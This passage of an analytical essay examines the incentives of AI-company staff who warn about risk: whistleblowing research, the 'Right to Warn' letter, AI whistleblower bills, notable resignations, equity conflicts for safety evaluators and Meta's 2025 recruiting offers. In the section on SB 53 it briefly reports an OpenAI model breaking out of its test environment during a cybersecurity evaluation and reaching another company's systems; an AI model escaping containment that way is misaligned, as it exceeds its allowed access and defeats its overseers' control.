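Research on corporate fraud offers firmer evidence on when employees speak up, because lawsuits eventually bring many frauds to light and researchers can then trace who exposed them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the securities regulator, whose job was to catch fraud, often didn't. In an early draft, employees were credited with 19% of the discoveries, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%.

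Money helped explain when employees exposed fraud. The US False Claims Act allows someone who exposes fraud against the government to receive part of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed roughly 40% of frauds in industries where this law applied, and fewer than 20% elsewhere. Without such a reward, employees seemed to lose by speaking up, according to the conclusion quoted in Business Ethics (2010). Reputation was a weak incentive for almost everyone except journalists covering big stories.

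If employees who exposed fraud rarely gained in reputation, those who expose an unsafe AI model might gain little too. That would weaken the criticism that AI staff issue warnings to win admiration. But accountants have no equivalent of the AI safety community, which honours people who speak out and sometimes employs them.

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looked at the opposite incentive. A company that exaggerates its profits keeps its share price high, and an employee with options benefits for as long as nobody finds out. The study compared the options given to ordinary staff at companies that shareholders had sued over false accounts between 1996 and 2011 (663 companies, according to Fortune, 2017) with those given at similar companies.

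According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the companies with false accounts granted ordinary staff options worth 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at the others. Among companies with false accounts, those that an employee exposed had granted 1.37%, and those that avoided a whistleblower had granted 2.44%, or

2.44 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 1.78 times as much.

Fortune gives the same 78% difference, but it puts the gap between companies with false accounts and others at only 14%. CFO's figures imply a gap of more than 50%, so its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

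Call and colleagues think that managers may have used options to discourage whistleblowing. Richard Sloan, in a published discussion of their paper, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. One alternative explanation is that fast-growing companies tend to grant more options, and their staff may be happier and less inclined to look for wrongdoing. The data also exclude undiscovered frauds, which are the cases where silence was most effective.

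It is debatable whether owning shares makes employees less willing to report wrongdoing. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that long-term shareholders gain if someone stops a fraud before it grows, so owning shares could make employees more willing to report it. An AI researcher who can't sell for two years has a similar reason to stop a dangerous release, if she expects the danger to become public within that time. A colleague who plans to sell next month would be better off financially if the danger became public after the sale.

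### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI developers to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to set up anonymous channels for raising those concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked developers not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

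Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return seven months earlier, but the numbers aren't comparable, because few people may have had a chance to sign the later letter. The anonymity is more informative. OpenAI had apologised two weeks before, yet no current employee put their name to a request for permission to criticise it.

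The anonymous signers won no public admiration, so status is an unlikely motive for them. They also took less risk, so their signatures don't show how much they would sacrifice. The signers who gave their names took more risk and could expect more credit. All the signers asked for an expert body to hear complaints, as the Ehrenreichs' theory predicts. But they also asked for the right to go to the public if that failed, and that right gives experts no special role.

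The letter described no particular incident. According to the New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the group accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first and of recklessly racing to build human-level AI. It is fair to call this vague, but the confidentiality agreements the signers were complaining about would have kept them from being much more specific.

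In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities. The Commission's rules forbid companies from obstructing such disclosures. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make them.

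### Whistleblower law

California was the first state to pass a law written for this problem, SB 53. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of frontier models from punishing or contractually silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while training a model may have to rely on older, weaker laws.

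The danger an employee reports must also meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had seen this coming would have struggled to argue that it might kill 50 people. She would have had a better case if OpenAI had also broken its published safety framework, because that would violate SB 53.

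The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers' reports that concern only a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. According to a summary on congress.wiki, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive her rights under the Act.

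The bill would have given OpenAI's former staff only limited protection. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) explains that it protects people who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A former employee who wanted to tell a newspaper that the company was reckless would still have to check what she had signed. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out some outside evaluators who test models under contract, and employees who report violations of state AI law.

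Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may keep their own objections quiet for fear of being dismissed too.

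The bill offers no reward for reporting, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The fraud research suggests that a reward would expose more dangers. It would also make whistleblowing weaker evidence of conviction, since some people would do it for the money. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should accept that trade-off, even if it makes staff's motives harder to study.

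Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The defence bill was still unsettled in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed lapses in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

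A separate House proposal could override California's law in the meantime. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the proposal would replace state safety laws for frontier models with federal rules. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

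## Staff who gave up shares and staff who accepted them

Employees who speak out without legal protection risk losing money, and the amount they think they are risking is evidence of how sincere they are. A few have given up shares in an AI developer, or believed they had, to leave or speak freely. Many more have accepted shares, including some who agree with much of the criticism of these companies.

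### What a resignation can reveal

A costly signal is an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how this could work in hiring. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would have found the degree much harder to get.

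Suppose an employee expects to lose C dollars by resigning and to gain other things worth B dollars, such as a new salary or public admiration. If V is what she would pay to stop taking part in work she thinks is dangerous, she resigns when V + B is greater than C. Anyone who sees her resign can infer that

V > C − B.

If an employee gives up $1 million in shares to leave with no other job lined up, leaving must be worth at least $1 million to her. If a rival has offered her $900,000 to replace the shares, we can infer only that leaving is worth at least $100,000 to her apart from that offer. If the rival has offered $1.2 million, we learn nothing about her principles, because she would have gained by leaving even if she had none.

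In practice, V also includes whatever else she disliked about the job, such as a bad manager or long hours. Everyone who resigns loses their unvested shares, so that loss alone doesn't show why they left. A large sacrifice is evidence that she believed in the danger, but she could still be wrong about it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned in April 2024. According to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly "around the time of AGI". OpenAI describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

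When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, he gave up his future pay there. He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement, believing this would cost him equity he had already earned. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the value of that equity at about $2 million.

On LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should reward Kokotajlo for refusing, and another user asked him how much he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Someone else asked whether this meant that his family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up, and he said it did. If the equity was worth $2 million, they were left with about

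$2 million × (15 ÷ 85) ≈ $350,000.

He added that they were doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

Kokotajlo kept his equity after OpenAI backed down, as he confirmed in May 2024. This doesn't much weaken his refusal to sign as evidence of his motives, because we are inferring them from what he expected to lose at the time.

His refusal also made him famous. TIME put him on its 2024 list of the most influential people in AI. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over by 2030. About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. A critic using Bourdieu's theory could say he exchanged money for prestige, which Bourdieu called symbolic capital.

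But he probably didn't plan this. He wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, but wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He could more easily have foreseen that people who worry about AI would respect him for refusing. One commenter in the same discussion argued that signing such an agreement should probably rule someone out of any leadership position in AI safety. Refusing may therefore have protected his career in that field, although only a very good career in the non-profit sector would have made up for $2 million.

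His later actions also fit the reason he gave. He used his freedom to speak when he helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter. In November 2025 he said that his median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved into the 2030s, which was awkward to admit because he had co-written *AI 2027*. His organisation has since brought its forecasts forward again.

Some LessWrong commenters discussed whether he had made the right choice. One asked whether his freedom to speak would do more good than keeping the money and donating it. A colleague who thought donating would do more good could have signed the agreement for altruistic reasons, and outsiders would have struggled to tell her from someone who just wanted the money.

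### Jacob Coxon and the reply from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His job was therefore to make models more capable rather than safer. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and said he was leaving the industry.

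Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for any of his shares to vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His resignation is a stronger signal than the loss of unvested shares usually is, because someone who was merely bored or tired would probably have waited another two months. For illustration, if Anthropic had granted him $4 million in shares over four years, an eighth of them would have vested at six months, so he could have earned $500,000 on top of his salary by staying until then.

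He still held shares in OpenAI, where he had spent most of his career. They may have made the loss easier to afford, and they left him with a stake in the industry he was criticising. Damage to Anthropic alone might have helped OpenAI and therefore him, but he attacked both companies in the same post. He also gained attention from the post, which drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint.

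Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, yet he also claimed that neither company was acting responsibly. He seems to have meant that racing towards superintelligence was irresponsible however carefully each company followed its own procedures. He expected that a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners or skipping oversight steps. His resignation is therefore evidence of how much he feared the future, not of past misconduct. Hinting at a scandal would have drawn more attention, which suggests that attention was not all he wanted.

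He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he said could help justify pushing ahead. If he was right, some of his colleagues held the kind of motivated belief we would expect from the experiments on financial stakes.

Mint reports that Coxon called for more coordination between companies and suggested that they might need to pause work on making models more capable. A pause would have created no jobs for experts in his field, and some of them might have lost their jobs, so his suggestion counts against the prediction drawn from the Ehrenreichs' theory. But Coxon had already decided to leave, so he had no job of his own to protect.

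The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure it does what people intend) and was not clearly on track to have one.

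Hubinger agreed with Coxon about what staff believe, but not necessarily about how the companies behave. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, so he could give a much lower figure for Coxon's period without contradicting himself.

Not all staff share either man's view. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* to happen, but that there is a lot of disagreement. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he seemed substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. The phrase "the people building AI" was probably too broad, at least for the more alarming dates.

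Hubinger's reply was poor advertising for Anthropic, since few customers or investors want to hear that a company has no plan for its main problem. He wrote it about two months before Anthropic's stock market listing. But Carlsmith had said similar things in public before the company hired him, so Hubinger had reason to think that Anthropic would tolerate it. The reply is good evidence against the idea that staff privately laugh at the risk, but weaker evidence of what Hubinger would sacrifice to reduce it.

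### Leavers with vested shares or new companies

Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left in May 2023 at the age of 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He probably gave up little that he needed by leaving. He may still be sincere, but we have to judge that from other evidence, such as his statement that part of him regretted his life's work.

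Someone who leaves a private company may have to keep their shares. Fortune's *I'm just stuck* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher who had $700,000 in OpenAI equity that he thought was overvalued and couldn't sell. He was not protesting about safety, but a former colleague who was protesting could be in the same position. Her criticism might hurt her savings, which would make it more credible but also give her a reason to keep it to herself.

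Ilya Sutskever kept far more. According to Hemmadi (2026), text messages between executives from November 2023, made public through Musk's lawsuit, put his vested stake at $4 billion. The earlier estimate of $700 million, based on his 2026 holding, was therefore probably much too low. The larger figure makes his vote to dismiss Altman look more costly, but his resignation in 2024 cost him little by comparison. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which competes with OpenAI for researchers and investors.

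Jan Leike joined Anthropic in the same month he left OpenAI. A researcher might make this move because they thought OpenAI had become careless or because they wanted shares in a fast-growing rival. Concern about safety or hope of financial gain could also explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI a few years earlier. They have since become extremely rich, but nobody could have counted on that at the time, so their wealth is weak evidence of why they left.

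A dismissal can't be a costly signal, because the employee didn't choose it. Fortune (2024) lists Leopold Aschenbrenner among the staff who had recently left OpenAI's safety work, but notes that the company had reportedly fired him for leaking information. His earlier actions might be costly signals. By his own account, he had refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023 and had taken a memo about poor security to the board. He later started an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

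| Person | What leaving cost | Stated reason | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) | Expected to lose about $2 million in vested equity; kept it | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | Founded a forecasting non-profit and campaigned for the right to warn |
| Jacob Coxon (Anthropic, 2026) | All his Anthropic shares, two months before the first would vest; kept OpenAI shares | Companies racing to superintelligence | Said he was leaving the industry and called for coordination and perhaps a pause |
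| Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023) | Probably little relative to his wealth | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Continued to warn the public |
| Jan Leike (OpenAI, 2024) | Future OpenAI pay, offset by a new job | OpenAI had moved away from a safety culture | Joined Anthropic within the month |
| Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI, 2024) | Little relative to a stake worth billions | A new project that mattered to him personally | Founded Safe Superintelligence |

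Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is the strongest evidence in the table of concern about safety, because he expected to lose most of what his family owned and had no employer offering to replace it. Coxon's resignation is the second strongest. The others may have cared just as much about safety, but people who cared less might also have resigned in their position.

### Why resignations can't measure sincerity

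In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). But some of them may have had better offers, and we can infer very little from a few resignations about how many of the remaining staff are sincere.

Suppose ten people resign over safety from a company with 5,000 employees. This could happen if only 20 employees would make a large sacrifice for safety and half of them think leaving is the best way to help. It could also happen if 2,000 would make such a sacrifice but only one in 200 of them thinks leaving would help.

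Hubinger and Coxon agreed that AI might kill everyone, but one stayed and the other left. A worried researcher could stay because she expects to make models safer, or because the company would replace her with someone less worried. If everyone who feared a dangerous release resigned, nobody would be left inside to argue against it. But a researcher who mainly wanted her next batch of shares could give the same reasons and believe them.

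### Carlsmith's case for taking the shares

Carlsmith's job at Anthropic was to help write Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its model to have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the job might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it could study dangerous behaviour in frontier models, set an example to other companies and support regulation. He weighed these benefits against the company's part in speeding up the AI race.

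He also supported an enforced global halt to building superintelligence until people understood much better how to do it safely. That would mean outsiders stopping his own employer, which the theories of the professional class predict staff will seldom propose.

One reader said that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of using convoluted reasoning to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. Both could be right, since a motivated belief feels honest to the person who holds it. But the post doesn't look like strategic framing, because someone trying to flatter his new employer would be unlikely to write that the company had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction.

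A different reader objected to the equity, arguing that someone whose job includes judging Claude's character should make sure they won't lose a huge sum if they conclude that more training or a release would be unsafe. The free-rider problem does little to weaken this incentive, because an evaluator's finding might be what stops a release. If she held $5 million in shares and stopping the release lowered their price by 10%, she would lose $500,000 by reporting her finding honestly.

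Carlsmith accepted that refusing the shares would go far towards solving this problem. But he pointed out that a salary can bias people too, because they may not want to risk losing it by annoying their colleagues. He said he was more concerned about being unbiased than about being visibly unbiased. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He might give up the shares later if his role, his influence or his understanding of the downsides changed.

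His openness about wanting some of the money for himself and his family counts in his favour, since someone concerned only with appearances would have mentioned only the donations. The plan's weakness is that he will still have the conflict of interest when he decides whether it has become too serious. He might find it harder to give up shares that have vested and risen in value than to refuse them at the start.

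It would help to know in advance what would change Carlsmith's mind. He did say he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone, and a reader asked what conditions would justify that. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, answered a similar question in an interview. He said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, which he called a difficult political judgement. Money is also most likely to influence the answer in these unclear cases.

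Carlsmith works on Claude's constitution, according to his profile at the research organisation Forethought (*Joe Carlsmith*). He started in mid-November 2025, so if the six-month rule Coxon described also applied to him, his first shares vested around May 2026.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people in the AI safety community have proposed that AI developers pay the staff who judge whether a model is safe entirely in cash, while keeping their total pay about the same. These staff would then lose nothing on shares by warning that a model is unsafe, so the change wouldn't depend on anyone's willpower.

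Critics of the proposal argue that owning shares can make an evaluator's warning more credible, because the warning becomes a costly signal. If she recommends stopping a release, she is visibly acting against her own interests, so her colleagues may take her more seriously. They may also see her as one of them, whereas a separately paid evaluator could seem like an outsider from a rival camp. Supporters reply that a company shouldn't need its evaluators to make a financial sacrifice before it listens to them. It should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk and then act on the estimate. One person who set out the objection agreed with this ideal but doubted that companies would meet it. He still favoured cash because he didn't expect every evaluator to be incorruptible.

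The cost is a weaker objection. One participant in the debate put a mid-level researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity for a thousand such people would take close to $600 million a year in cash. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and for 50 of them the bill would be about

50 × $850,000 × 2/3 ≈ $28 million,

which a company that raises billions can afford.

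Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. If a company paid its testers in cash but let executives with billions of dollars in shares decide whether to release a model, the testers' reports would be less biased but the release decision might not be. Extending the rule to leaders would be more useful, but getting them to accept it would be much harder. Carlsmith raised a related problem. If safety staff refused equity and got nothing in its place, the best-paid jobs would all be in making models more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to choose them.

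Others have suggested changing what the reward depends on. A company could pay evaluators a large prize once events proved them right, but then only people with other income could afford to do the work, and evaluators who correctly warned of extinction would never be paid. "Windfall equity" would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Someone would have to judge when that had happened, and a company's own shareholders would be a poor choice.

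## Rival pay offers to AI researchers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered researchers at other companies pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more, and some declined. Anthropic's chief executive took his employees' refusals as a sign that they believed in the company's mission. But they also held Anthropic shares, which were rising very quickly in value, so they may not have given up much by staying.

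### What Meta offered, and to whom

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that he visited some candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. It also reports that the largest packages were worth $300 million over four years and that some offers compensated recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers.

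Nearly all the sums are reported but unconfirmed. The best-known figure came from a competitor, Sam Altman, who said in June that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, implied at an internal meeting that Meta might have offered that much only to a few very senior people. A researcher whom Meta had recruited also denied that anyone was getting such a bonus (Bort and Temkin, 2025, *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*). Altman had a reason to quote a high figure because it made the people who stayed with him look principled, and Meta had a reason to play it down because the next recruit would ask for the same.

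At least seven people went from OpenAI to Meta, according to Fortune (2025). They included Shengjia Zhao and Trapit Bansal, who had helped create OpenAI's o-series models. Nolan (2025) names several others in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*. Ruoming Pang left Apple for a package at Meta that reportedly exceeded $200 million, while median pay for a research scientist there was around $400,000 a year (Fortune (2025)).

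Some of the people who refused later changed their minds. Matt Deitke reportedly turned down $125 million to stay with his start-up, Vercept. He joined Meta after Zuckerberg met him and doubled the offer. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* reproduces the post in which he announced the move. The post confirms that he took the job, but not how much he was offered.

Meta also approached staff at Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. The reported offers ranged from $200 million to $1 billion over several years. Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent* reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the company had made offers but said the details were wrong. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the lab, reportedly refused up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "ridiculous", but he joined Meta in October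 2025. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that Thinking Machines confirmed the move and said he had personal reasons. Nobody has confirmed what Meta paid him.

Tulloch resigned from Meta in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until the company launched its new models and its assistant, Muse. CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* says he gave no reason. Others left much sooner, including Ethan Knight, who quit the core team of Meta's new laboratory within weeks of joining, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025).

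By April 2026, five of Thinking Machines' founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). Refusing an offer may be a matter of principle, a step in a negotiation or a preference that lasts a few months. Using refusals as evidence of commitment therefore requires checking where the people were working a year later.

### Retention at the four companies

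Two firms have compared how well AI developers keep their staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of recruits still at each company after two years. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports Zeki's results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

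| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire's retention figures can't show who resisted Meta's offers, because they came out in May 2025, before most of the recruiting drive. The figures cover people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was small then, and if it hired 200 people in that period, its two-percentage-point lead over DeepMind amounts to four people. The figure for Meta covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI staff separately.

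SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire expected some of this, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. Meta had the best ratio of hires to departures among the big technology companies, with two engineers joining for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

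Zeki's ratios favour companies that are growing quickly, because hiring raises the number of arrivals even if people leave just as often. We can roughly correct for this. With 22 arrivals for each departure, a company grows by 21 people each time one leaves. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by about 97%. If 2025 was a typical year, departures came to

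152% ÷ 21 ≈ 7%

of the staff Anthropic had at the start of the year, and

97% ÷ 4.7 ≈ 21%

of the staff OpenAI had. So Anthropic's people probably did leave less often. But Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, and anyone who left would lose the unvested ones.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If most of them had been looking for a more cautious employer, Meta should have attracted far fewer. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of cash-heavy offers, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to list on the stock market, and they did not cite safety.

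### Anthropic's refusal to match the offers

Dario Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that he had told all staff Anthropic would not respond individually to Meta's offers (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate it. Amodei compared Meta's choice of whom to recruit to Zuckerberg throwing a dart at a board of names, and said that being picked this way shouldn't earn someone ten times more than an equally skilled colleague.

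Amodei said that Meta had recruited far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff wouldn't talk to Zuckerberg. In his view, Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", namely belief in the mission.

The policy also saved Anthropic a great deal of money. Anthropic could have afforded to match one $100 million offer, but under its system of fixed levels, it would have had to pay the same to everyone at that employee's level. So we can't tell from the policy alone whether fairness or cost mattered more to Amodei.

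Anthropic employees who turned Meta down could not expect a raise for doing so, which makes their behaviour more informative about their motives. Someone who refuses an outside offer and then gets a raise has given up less than it seems, and may have wanted the raise all along.

Altman appealed to his staff's ideals and their finances in the same message. He wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that OpenAI was reviewing pay across the company, according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. He also told them that OpenAI's stock had much more upside than Meta's.

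### How much pay people give up for work they value

Amodei thought his staff were giving up pay for a job with other attractions. Economists call the pay they give up a compensating wage differential. The term also covers the extra pay that an unattractive job must offer, which is why night shifts often pay more than day shifts. Meta's offers may have been so large partly because researchers preferred to work elsewhere.

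Such differentials are hard to measure because the most able people tend to get both higher pay and better conditions. A simple comparison of salaries might therefore suggest that scientists demand extra pay to accept research freedom. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) studied biologists who had received several job offers after their postdoctoral work. It compared offers made to the same person, so differences in ability couldn't distort the result. Employers that let scientists publish and pursue their own research offered about 25% less. This pattern disappeared when Stern ignored who had received each offer.

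A company's social responsibility can have a similar effect. Vanessa Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, invited freelancers on an online marketplace to bid for a short job. She told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility, and this group asked for 44% less than the others.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry business and varied the hourly wage and what they told job seekers about its social purpose. Mentioning the purpose raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately.

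Even a cynical employer can therefore profit from announcing a mission, but only because some applicants care about it. If Anthropic's mission helps it recruit for lower pay, that is a reason to wonder about the company's motives and also evidence that some of its recruits are sincere.

These experiments involved small jobs and small sums, so they do not show that a freelancer who asks for a few dollars less would also turn down a very large sum. The scientists in Stern's study were making real career decisions, but they could compare the salaries directly. An Anthropic researcher who moved to Meta would mostly lose shares, and their value to her depended on what she expected to happen to the company.

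### A $100 million refusal

Suppose a researcher held $5 million of Anthropic shares at the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, and that she would have forfeited all of them by accepting $100 million from Meta. For the shares to be worth as much as the offer, they had to grow twentyfold, which meant a company worth $1.23 trillion. NDTV Profit put the listing price at $83 a share, which implied a company value of about $1.5 trillion. At that value, her shares would have been worth

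$5 million × (1,500 ÷ 61.5) ≈ $122 million,

before dilution and tax. It looks in hindsight as though she made a shrewd investment. But she couldn't know this in 2025, and her motives depend on what she expected then.

By August 2025, Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, according to Shibu (2025), in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*, which would have made her shares worth about $14 million. Suppose she thought there was a 5% chance that the company would reach $1.5 trillion, and that otherwise it would stay at $170 billion. Her shares were then worth about

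0.05 × $122 million + 0.95 × $14 million ≈ $19 million

to her on average. By refusing, she gave up some $81 million for other reasons. If she put the chance at 80%, the same sum comes to about $100 million, and she gave up nothing. An outsider would see the same refusal in both cases.

Anthropic's staff had some reason for optimism in 2025, though an 80% chance sounds extremely high. In the interview where he credited the mission, Amodei said that revenue had been growing tenfold each year. He said two more years of this growth would take it "well into the hundred billions", but stressed that he wasn't predicting it. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, talked to researchers who had received large offers. He told MacLellan (2025), in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*, that many were betting their shares in a younger company would end up worth more.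 Others said they cared more about the mission, and Agrawal thought they meant it.

The researcher may also have cared about both the mission and the money. If she valued Anthropic's mission as highly as Burbano's freelancers valued their employer's good works, she would have stayed for 44% less than the rival offer, or $56 million. Her shares would then have needed to grow about elevenfold rather than twentyfold.

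The example changes if some of her shares had already vested, because people who leave usually keep those. If half had vested, she would have given up only $2.5 million in unvested shares by going to Meta, and those shares would have had to grow fortyfold in value to match the offer. At the listing price they were worth $61 million, so she would have been $39 million better off accepting Meta's offer. Long-serving staff who refused may therefore have sacrificed more than their total wealth suggests. However, Anthropic would have kept granting shares to someone who stayed, and much of Meta's pay came in its own stock, which could fall.

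### Colleagues, freedom and being ahead

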